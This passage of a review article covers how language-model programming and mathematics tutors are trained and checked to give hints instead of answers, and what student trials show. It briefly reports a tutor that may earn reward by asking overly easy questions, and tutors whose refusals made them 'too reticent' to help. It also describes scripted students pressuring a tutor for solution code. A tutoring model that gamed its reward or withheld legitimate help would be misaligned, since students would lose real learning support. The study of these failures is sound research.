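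The DPO model and the model trained only to imitate GPT-4o each gave the final answer in only 1% of replies, so better examples account for that improvement. DPO training did raise the predicted chance that the student would answer correctly, to 65% compared with 47% for the imitation model.

Part of this gain may come from the model asking easier questions. In one problem, strawberries cost $50 a dozen, and the student struggles to compare this with the selling price for half a dozen. The DPO model asks what 50 divided by 2 is. A student can answer that without understanding why the price has to be halved, so rewarding the model when the student's next answer is correct can encourage it to help too much.

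The newest of these studies gives preference training only modest support. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by SFT on about 200,000 tutor turns, then by DPO on about 29,000 preference pairs. Each pair contained a good reply and a version that GPT-4.1 had made worse in one respect, such as by revealing the answer. Human raters preferred the SFT model to the untuned one in 67.6% of comparisons, but preferred the DPO model to the SFT model in only 35.3%. Raters could declare a tie, so the second figure doesn't mean that DPO made the model worse.

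Preference pairs can target a specific fault. The Qwen tutor often miscopied numbers from the problem or the student's work, so Petukhova and colleagues added 20,000 pairs in which the rejected reply contained altered numbers. The share of replies that GPT-5 judged free of factual errors rose from 60% to 70%. A team could build similar pairs in which the student insists on a solution, the preferred reply is a patient second hint, and the rejected reply is the finished code.

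### Rewarding whole conversations

Reinforcement learning deals with later turns more directly, because the model practises on conversations that contain its own earlier replies. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had their tutor hold eight conversations about each mathematics problem with a simulated student. Each conversation received this reward:

reward = s − λ × (1 − a)

The solve rate s is the share of the student's final attempts that are correct. The value a is 1 if every model judge accepts the tutoring and 0 otherwise, and λ is the penalty. Training makes the tutor's words more likely in conversations that scored above the average of their group of eight, and less likely in those that scored below it.

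Suppose a student's solve rate is 1 when the tutor gives the answer and 0.4 when the tutor gives hints. If the penalty for giving the answer is λ = 0.5, giving the answer earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and hints earn 0.4, so training favours giving the answer. If λ = 1.5, giving the answer earns −0.5, so training favours hints.

The leak rate fell sharply at the highest penalty, but it did not fall steadily as the penalty increased. It was 10.6% with λ = 0.75, 18.4% with λ = 1, and 5.4% with λ = 1.5. Chance differences between training runs may explain the uneven pattern, so a team should repeat the training before relying on a particular setting.

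The 5.4% of conversations with a leak is for conversations of at most eight tutor replies. If every conversation had eight replies and leaks were independent, about 0.7% of replies would contain a leak, as would about 13% of 20-reply conversations.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, tried the method on science questions from Chinese primary-school pupils. Their dataset, SocraticEdu, contains 797 conversations, about half reconstructed from the logs of a real question-and-answer platform and half generated by a model. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these conversations and then applied reinforcement learning with this reward:

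reward = α × (rise in the level of thinking) + β × (engagement) − γ × (share of key terms revealed)

A model judge rated the level of thinking on a six-step scale, from remembering to creating. A leak occurred when the tutor used a term the pupil was supposed to discover, such as "photosynthesis", before the pupil did.

The best version had γ = 0, meaning no penalty for revealing terms, and leaked in 13.3% of conversations. A version with γ = 0.2 leaked in 23.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty conflicts with the other rewards, but they tested only 30 questions, so the difference is between four leaks and seven. The measure also wouldn't count a leak if the tutor explained the whole idea without using a listed term.

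The table compares leak rates across the three studies that report them alongside an SFT baseline. Each cell also gives a measure of the student's success. For Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, this is the rise in the simulated student's solve rate, in percentage points. For Scarlatos and colleagues, it is the predicted chance of a correct next answer, and for Wang and colleagues, the share of conversations in which the simulated pupil reached the idea without a leak.

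| Study | Untuned: leaks; success | SFT: leaks; success | Preference training: leaks; success | Reinforcement learning: leaks; success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, per conversation | 29.3%; +11.3 | 36.0%; +8.9 | 35.6%; +16.4 | 5.4%; +21.2 |
| Scarlatos and colleagues, per reply | 6%; 43% | 10%; 47% | 1%; 65% | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, per conversation | 30.0%; 30.0% | 26.7%; 50.0% | Not tested | 13.3%; 63.3% |

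None of the SFT models in the table clearly leaked less than its untuned base model. The drop from 30.0% to 26.7% is one conversation out of 30. The model that Scarlatos and colleagues trained by SFT on GPT-4o's replies, which is not in the table, did leak less, in only 1% of replies, so the result depends on whose answers the model imitates. Reinforcement learning has the best results, but only the first study provides strong evidence for it, and all three studies used models in place of students. In the first study, the tutor was also trained and tested with the same simulated student, so it may have learned what works on that model.

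*SocraticAI* (2026), from City University of Hong Kong, describes a way to make the tutor's practice harder. A stronger model learns to produce tasks and wrong solutions that expose the tutor's weaknesses, while the tutor learns to give better hints on them. The project has used its tutor in a programming course but does not report how often the tutor gives away solutions.

### Teaching rules in the prompt

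A team can also describe the teaching it wants in the system prompt, without changing the model's weights. This works only if the model follows such instructions reliably, so Google's LearnLM team (2024) trained for that ability in *LearnLM*. The team began each training conversation with a different instruction describing how its tutor behaves. One might ban giving the answer, and another might tell the tutor to move on after three correct answers. The team avoided vague instructions because a model learns to ignore text that doesn't help it predict the reply.

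The team also had people judge how well replies followed the instructions, and used these judgements for reinforcement learning. They found supervised fine-tuning somewhat helpful and reinforcement learning much more helpful, because human preferences capture fine distinctions in long conversations. They mixed all this data into the general training of Gemini, Google's main model, to keep the model from losing other skills.

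To test LearnLM, educators acted as students in 49 scenarios, with at least ten messages per conversation, and other experts compared the transcripts. These experts preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it came from, with an average preference strength of 13%. The educators who played the students had no substantial preference. Some who preferred LearnLM praised it for not giving away answers, but one commenter called it "too reticent" with a student who needed help.

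The test by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues fits that complaint. LearnLM 2.0 Flash leaked in only 0.9% of conversations, but it raised the simulated student's solve rate by just 4.3 points. The untuned Qwen2.5-7B leaked far more often but raised the solve rate by 11.3 points. So a very low leak rate can come from a tutor that helps very little.

Study modes in consumer chatbots use the same approach. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's study mode, launched in July 2025, ran on system instructions written with teachers and other experts. It warned that the mode could behave inconsistently between conversations, and planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. Users could switch study mode off mid-conversation, so a student who wanted the answer could still get it. Google added a similar mode, Guided Learning, to Gemini in August 2025.

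### Checking each reply

Pisan goes further by enforcing the rules with software around the model. The tutor serves two university courses on data structures and uses untuned commercial models.

Before each reply, an ordinary program sets the highest level of help the tutor may give. It uses records of what the student has mastered and never reads the student's message, so the wording of the message can't change the limit. Weaker students get a higher limit. A student who shows faulty code can usually get at least a description in words of the approach, but exams and penalties for misconduct override this.

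The tutor model then writes a draft. A second program scans it for solution code and replaces any it finds. In risky situations, such as when the student has demanded the code, a model judge compares the draft with the limit. The judge doesn't see the student's message either. If it rejects the draft, the tutor rewrites it once. If the new draft still contains solution code, the student gets a standard pointer instead.

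The system guarantees only that the student's words can't raise the limit and that the scanner will catch code that fits its patterns. The scanner misses solutions written in plain prose or another programming language. To catch these, the system depends on the judge, a language model that can make mistakes.

An imperfect check can still help a lot. If a tutor leaks the solution in 3% of replies and the judge misses one leak in ten, 0.3% of replies still leak. Over 20 independent replies, the chance of at least one leak falls from 46% to about 6%. The real benefit may be smaller, because the tutor model and the judge can both mistake a solution phrased as a question for a hint.

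Pisan set four acceptance criteria and tested the system with scripted students. Some students sincerely asked for help, and others demanded the code or tried to talk the tutor into giving it.

| What the test measures | Required | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Solution code that reaches a student | None | None |
| Sincere requests where the judge demands a new draft | At most 5%, and no reply blocked | 0% |
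| Replies under pressure that respect the limit and contain no solution code | At least 95% | 100% |
| Exams passed through manipulation or a grading fault | None | None |

The second criterion matters because students who meet too many refusals may go back to an ordinary chatbot. In the first run, the judge required a new draft for 43% of the sincere requests, and only 54% of the replies under pressure seemed to respect the limit. Many of those apparent failures were errors by the auditing model, which didn't have the course materials the tutor was citing and so classified the citations as invented. Correcting these errors raised the 54% to about 77%.

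Pisan then had the judge give a reason for each objection, which made the remaining faults much easier to fix. For example, the tutor had invented citations because its instructions required a source for every claim about the course.

The 100% is weaker evidence than it looks, because each run had only about two dozen turns. With 24 successes out of 24, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. Pisan also used the same scripted messages to improve the system and to produce its final score. Showing that fewer than 1% of replies fail would take about 300 new test turns without a failure. That should cost less than $15, since a run of two dozen turns cost less than a dollar.

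No real students took part in the evaluation, so it doesn't show how the tutor handles their messages or whether they would keep using it. Pisan plans a controlled study and makes no claim about learning.

### Cost and upkeep

| Method | Main cost | To change a teaching rule | When the base model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Collecting and selecting answers | Revise the examples and train again | Train and test again |
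| Preference training | Producing good and bad replies | Revise the pairs and train again | Train and test again, perhaps with new bad replies |
| Reinforcement learning | Thousands of simulated conversations and their judges | Change the reward and train again | Train and test again |
| System prompt | Extra tokens in every request | Edit the text | Test again |
| Checks on each reply | Building the software, extra model calls and some delay | Edit the program or the judge's instructions | Test again |

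Training can be cheap. Sonkar and colleagues needed about 18 hours on a graphics card for a full cycle of SFT, data generation, preference training and testing. Paying people to write, select and judge the replies usually costs more. A team can reuse much of that work, but it can't move the tuned weights to a new base model, because even a small LoRA adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights.

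The LearnLM team heard from schools and companies that tuning a model for each application can work for a while, but that cost, maintenance and the rapid improvement of base models make it impractical. The team expects prompting to remain the best way for most developers to specify how a tutor should behave. This is Google's view of its own customers, and Google sells access to the models they would prompt. However, the CS50 and GuideLM teams had similar concerns about tuning.

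Tuning makes more sense for a university that runs a small open model on its own computers, because the university can keep the same base model for years and small models are often worse at following long instructions. It would still need checks on the replies. But a check can't write a good hint, so the more often the model's first draft is good, the less often the student gets only a standard pointer.

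## Whether students learn more from hints

Only tests on students can check the last of the five premises, that students taught this way learn more.

### Performance with the tutor, without it, and on new problems

For the student whose loop skips element 0, a study could measure performance with the tool, which is whether the student gets this program to work while the tutor is available. It could measure later performance without the tool, such as whether the student fills an array correctly in an exam. Or it could measure transfer, which is whether the student can use the idea in a new kind of problem, such as a loop that should read every letter of a word but misses one.

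A student who copies the tool's solution performs perfectly while using the tool, but may do no better on the other two measures. Even good help has a smaller effect on later problems than on the current one. *Scaling, Demonstrating and Personalizing* (Worden and Heffernan, 2026) summarises several trials on ASSISTments, an online platform for school mathematics. In one trial, students who received AI-written feedback were 16% more likely to correct their current answer, but only 7% more likely to get the next problem right.

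Expert ratings, such as the academics' marks for GuideLM, don't measure any of the three. A rater sees the tutor's question but not whether the student then traces the loop, guesses or leaves the chat. A high rating is at best the rater's informed prediction that a student will learn something from the reply.

Few studies test such predictions. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* sorts 88 studies by the strongest evidence each offers about learners. Of these, 76 at least assess teaching quality, but only 10 measure what people learned, and only one of those 10 meets the survey's strict standard for transfer or delayed retention. Not all of the 88 studies set out to show that students learn.

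### An open chatbot and a hinting chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared hints with unrestricted help in a large high school in Turkey. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

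The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. The control group had only the textbook and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window to GPT-4 with a short prompt to help the student solve the problem. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with a much longer prompt that included instructions to ask for the student's work first, start with as little information as possible, and never give the full solution.

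GPT Tutor's prompt included teachers' notes on each problem. In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If the student had made no progress, the model was to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the student gave the slope as 2, the model was to warn them that they couldn't read the slope directly from an equation in that form.

The table shows the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated from the estimates in the study's working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

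| Group | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.421 | 0.267 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.645 | 0.317 |

Compared with students who had a textbook, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor, the chatbot that gives hints, scored 127% higher in practice and almost the same on the exam. The 95% intervals for the exam effect, calculated from the published standard errors, are −0.10 to −0.01 for GPT Base and −0.03 to +0.02 for GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor therefore avoided most or all of the harm, but its students learned only about as much as those with a textbook.

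The students misjudged how much they had learned. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam. Satisfaction surveys like the one at EPFL therefore can't replace a test of what students learned.

Besides giving hints, GPT Tutor had the correct solution in its prompt, while GPT Base had to work it out. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Some of the harm could therefore have come from GPT Base giving wrong answers, rather than from it giving answers instead of hints.

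Bastani and colleagues consider copying the main cause. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" GPT Base's arithmetic errors, which students should have been able to catch, lowered practice scores about as much as its logical errors did. Students using GPT Tutor sent more messages and more often attempted the problem themselves.

One of their regressions gives a rough idea of how much each cause contributed. For problems on which GPT Base made no errors, the estimated exam loss is 0.035, about two thirds of the overall loss of 0.054. But the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.09 to a gain of 0.02, so the split is very uncertain. A current model would get nearly all of these problems right, but that would give students more reason to copy its answers.

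Both chatbots used the same GPT-4 model with different prompts, so the trial is evidence about hinting, not about supervised fine-tuning. The exam came right after the practice period, so it didn't measure what students remembered a month later.

### Hints and answers after a first attempt

Students using GPT Base could ask for the answer before trying anything. Seeing the answer after an honest attempt may be much less harmful. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) tested this with 400 adults in the United States who had failed a question about setting up an equation for a fence.

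Each participant practised on three problems. One was to write an equation for a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate (2x + 2y − 10 = 500). Participants had to submit an equation before they got any help, and were then randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups saw the correct equation, either alone, with a general explanation, or with an explanation that also covered their own error. The fourth group chatted with a tutor, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with a Socratic prompt, which gave the correct equation if the participant still didn't have it after six tutor replies.

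The final test had three harder versions of the practice problems, one problem about a fence with a missing side, and one that combined several features.

| Feedback after each attempt | Practised skills | Missing side | Combined problem | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct equation | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 |
| Equation and general explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 |
| Equation and personal explanation | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 |
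| Socratic tutor | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 |

On the practised skills, the tutor's group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than the average of the two groups with explanations. The 95% interval runs from just above 0 to about 18 points. On the other two problems, the tutor made no detectable difference. Asher and colleagues had predicted that the tutor wouldn't help at all.

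This is closer than the Turkish trial to a test of hints against solutions, because the other three groups saw the right equation as soon as they had tried. But the tutor also let people try again and encouraged them, and either could have produced the gain. Working with the tutor also took almost twice as long. In the extra six and a half minutes, people working at the pace of the group that saw only the correct equation could have done nearly three more problems. Nobody has tested whether doing those extra problems would have taught them as much as the tutor did.

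Participants who used the tutor found the session less frustrating and more interesting, even though it took longer. They reached the right equation in the chat after 64% of their errors, so the tutor's questions were mostly not too hard for them.

### Tuned tutors with real students

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial that used LearnLM, which Google had trained for teaching with SFT and other methods. For seven weeks in 2025, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools worked on Eedi, an online mathematics platform. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help.

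The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a pre-written hint about their particular mistake. The other 74 got a chat session. The platform randomly assigned each session either to a human tutor, who wrote the messages, or to LearnLM, which drafted messages for a human tutor to approve, edit or replace. LearnLM's prompt included an explanation of the likely misconception and an instruction to guide the pupil towards finding the mistake.

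The table shows the share of successes after each kind of help, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. Each interval has a 95% probability of including the true value under the study's statistical model.

| What the pupil did next | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the same question correctly | 65.4% (63.8 to 66.9) | 91.2% (88.5 to 93.6) | 93.0% (90.4 to 95.3) |
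| Answered at least one later question in the unit correctly | 86.8% (85.7 to 88.0) | 94.9% (92.6 to 96.8) | 95.4% (93.1 to 97.1) |
| Answered the first question of the next unit correctly | 56.2% (54.2 to 58.2) | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) |

The last row is the best measure of transfer, because the next unit covers a different topic and the pupil answers its first question without help. LearnLM's lead over the human tutors was 5.5 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The study's estimated probability that LearnLM's support was better is 93.6%, which is promising but not conclusive. LearnLM's 10-point lead over the pre-written hints is much clearer.

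A qualified teacher approved or edited every message in these sessions, so the results are for LearnLM and a teacher together. The tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% counting those in which they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji. But if every draft had the same chance of being edited, only about 23% of sessions with five drafts would have had no edits.

Tutors made 44% of their edits to adjust the pace, mainly when more questions would have exasperated the pupil, and another 20% to change the tone. They found only five factual errors. So they rarely had to correct LearnLM's mathematics, but they often had to decide when it should stop hinting. The trial had no unsupervised sessions, so we don't know whether some pupils would have given up without a tutor's intervention or learned more from persisting.

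The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because no pupils worked with an untuned Gemini under the same prompt. It doesn't compare hints with solutions either, since even the control group received hints. And because each pupil switched between human tutors and LearnLM, the trial couldn't measure the effect of working with either for months.

*Exploring the Impact of Different Assistance Approaches on Students' Performance* (2025) compares a tuned model with general ones in an engineering course in China. Researchers randomly assigned 218 students to five kinds of support, balancing the groups by earlier grades. The students spent six months building a prototype on a programmable chip. Those with an "expert-tuned" model did better than those with general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The projects of students with general chatbots were not significantly better than those of earlier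 students without support.

Here "expert" means expert in hardware, not in teaching. The researchers trained the model on about 300,000 examples of hardware code and combined it with components that retrieved information and checked its output. The grade was for a project made with the tool, so better generated code could have raised the grade even if students learned no more. The researchers also couldn't stop students from using other chatbots privately.

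Worden and Heffernan describe a more relevant study of a model tuned on teachers' written feedback. It involved 11 teachers and 322 students, who answered mathematics questions in a few words. The study used a crossover design, so the same students received different kinds of feedback at different times. They got short, long or encouraging feedback from GPT-4o, or feedback from the tuned model.

Only the encouraging feedback helped on both the next problem and later related ones. The other kinds helped little or harmed learning, which Worden and Heffernan attribute to giving away too much. This is only weak evidence against tuning on teachers' answers, because their summary gives no separate figures for the tuned model. It also doesn't say whether anyone had selected teachers' feedback that withheld solutions. The benefit of encouragement is surprising, since the correlational studies of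 tutoring chats found none, and it needs to be replicated.

Ross and colleagues announced an A/B test of GuideLM that would randomly assign students to different versions of the tool. Their 2025 paper contains only the academics' ratings, so it doesn't show whether students learn more with GuideLM than with GPT-4o.

Such a test could answer the question if it compared scores on UNSW's final exam, which students take without DCC Help. Counting how many students fix their errors would favour the version that gives away more. A trial would need about 270 students per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24 standard deviations, as in the fence study. A single DCC Help cohort had 2,565 students. But many students use the tool only occasionally, so the effect on exam scores would probably be smaller and the trial would have to be larger.

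### When telling works better

Tutors who withhold too much leave students floundering, and tutors who tell too much leave them with nothing to do. In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study computer tutors, called the choice between giving and withholding information the assistance dilemma. A small model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a hint leads the student to the missing step with probability p. The student learns an amount g if it does and f if it doesn't, while reading the solution teaches s. The hint is then better on average if:

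p > (s − f) / (g − f)

With invented values of g = 0.6, s = 0.3 and f = 0.1, the hint is better if it works more than 40% of the time. An advanced student for whom hints work 80% of the time should get the hint, but a beginner for whom they work 20% of the time should read the solution.

In many experiments on worked examples, beginners learned more from studying solved problems than from solving the same kind of problems alone. According to cognitive load theory, this is because beginners working alone spend effort searching for the next step. The advantage shrinks as students gain expertise, and can reverse, because they end up reading explanations of what they already know. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect.

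Worden and Heffernan's trials with tens of thousands of ASSISTments users fit this pattern. AI-written explanations, which show every step of a solution, worked better than no support, and the benefit was larger for students with less knowledge. But the trials didn't compare explanations with hints.

Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, also found that among 274 participants, those given help written by ChatGPT learned significantly more than those given none. Their gains did not differ significantly from those of participants given help written by human tutors, but this doesn't prove that the two kinds of help are equivalent.

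The best-known general criticism of withholding answers is the 2006 paper "Why minimal guidance during instruction does not work". In it, Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argue that discovery learning and similar methods fail because they leave students to find out too much for themselves. Asher and colleagues apply this concern to AI tutors, warning that badly chosen hint questions can leave a student with several questions they can't answer instead of one.

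Defenders of hints can reply that a good tutor's guidance isn't minimal. The fence tutor split each problem into smaller questions and responded to every answer. Everyone in that study had failed the screening question, yet the tutor's questions worked at least as well as explanations. Participants also found the tutor's sessions less draining and effortful, and this difference was even larger for those who scored lowest on the screening question. But the participants were adults working on a narrow task, and Asher and colleagues themselves expect Socratic questions to fail students who lack the basics.

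A tutor can also combine the two by starting with a worked example on a different problem, or by explaining the step after its hints have failed, as the fence tutor did after six replies. In the model above, explaining after a failed hint raises f. If f rises from 0.1 to 0.25, the hint needs to work only 14% of the time, and even the beginner does better by trying the hint first. Trying it still takes time and patience, which the formula leaves out.

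The evidence supports requiring students to attempt a problem before they get the answer. It also suggests that well-chosen questions can help students learn more when they know enough to use them, but it doesn't show that hints are always better.

### Students who ignore the tutor or leave it

Hints also won't help if too many refusals drive students back to open chatbots, as Pisan fears, and the harm found in Turkey could then return. In that trial, staff watched the classrooms to keep students off other websites. If 40% of GPT Tutor's students had switched to an open chatbot and lost as much as GPT Base's students, the group's average exam loss would have been about 0.024 instead of 0.004.

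Many students use chatbots for answers. Ahtisham and colleagues cite surveys of college students in science and technology subjects in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut.

Students may also ignore a tutor. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial that Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low ran with Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, in 18 middle schools. Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but students engaged with it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as with Khan Academy's exercises alone. An earlier analysis of human tutoring had found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations.

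DCC Help responds only when a student types a command, so better hints would reach only students who ask for them. One option is to have the tutor start the conversation. The fence tutor appeared after every attempt, whether or not the participant asked for help, and people didn't find this more frustrating. However, they were paid to finish and had no deadline.

*Beyond Access* (2026) compared statistics students by how they had used a language model. Students who used it for guidance did not do clearly better during practice. On a quiz without help, they scored 23 points higher than students who had used no model (95% interval 5 to 39) and 16 points higher than those with unrestricted use (−0.4 to 33). But ordinary course records like these are hard to interpret, because students choose how to use a tutor and those who seek guidance may be more diligent to begin with.

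Records can also make AI feedback look harmful when it isn't. *It's Complicated* (2026) examined a live programming course in which students who had earlier received AI feedback on the same part of the course were less likely to solve the final project. The feedback may have harmed them, or weaker students may have needed it more. Telling these explanations apart requires randomly assigning which students get feedback.

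### Two students with the same bug

Suppose two students send DCC Help the program with the loop `for (int i = 1; i < 10; i++)`. One is a beginner who thinks an array of ten has elements 1 to 10 and copied the print statement from the exercise. The other has written dozens of loops and started this one at 1 by mistake. The tutor's reply to both is, "Which elements have a value when the loop ends?"

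The advanced student answers "1 to 9", remembers element 0 and fixes the loop. The beginner also answers "1 to 9", but concludes that element 10 is missing and changes the condition to `i <= 10`. The program now writes past the end of the array, so the hint has led to a worse bug. This student first needs to be told that `int marks[3]` has the elements `marks[0]`, `marks[1]` and `marks[2]`, and no `marks[3]`. After that, the same question is a good hint. The explanation would only give the advanced student more to read.

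A student's error sometimes shows what kind of help they need. Worden and Heffernan use a problem in which a bakery that used 560 kg of sugar last month uses 30% more this month. A student who answers 168 has calculated 30% correctly but forgotten to add it, while one who answers 590 has added 30 to 560 and doesn't understand percentages. Worden and Heffernan expect a reminder to read carefully to help the first student, and feedback about the method to help the second. A model could learn that distinction from selected tutor answers, because the student's question includes the wrong number.

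In the array example, the two messages are identical. Suppose 30% of the students who send this program are beginners, and tutors who know the students always choose correctly, giving beginners an explanation and the rest a bare question. Training on those answers without any information about the students pushes the model towards giving the explanation 30% of the time, whoever is asking. The reply would then be wrong for the student in 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases, compared with 30% if the model always sent the bare question.

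Training pairs could teach the choice only if they included what the tutor knew about the student, such as earlier errors or completed exercises, and if the same program appeared with different student histories and different answers. Tutoring systems rarely use such information. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* found that only 20 of its 88 studies explicitly estimated what the learner knew, felt or wanted, and only 14 used the estimate to choose the help. Pisan's system adapts its help outside the model, by giving weaker students a higher limit.

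Even with better records of the student, a course could not tell whether the tutor chose the right kind of help, because a forum records what the tutor wrote but not what the student could do afterwards. To find out, the course could randomly vary the help students get for the same error, and later give each student a similar problem to solve without the tool. It could then keep the kinds of answer that worked for beginners and the kinds that worked for advanced students, instead of those senior tutors liked best.
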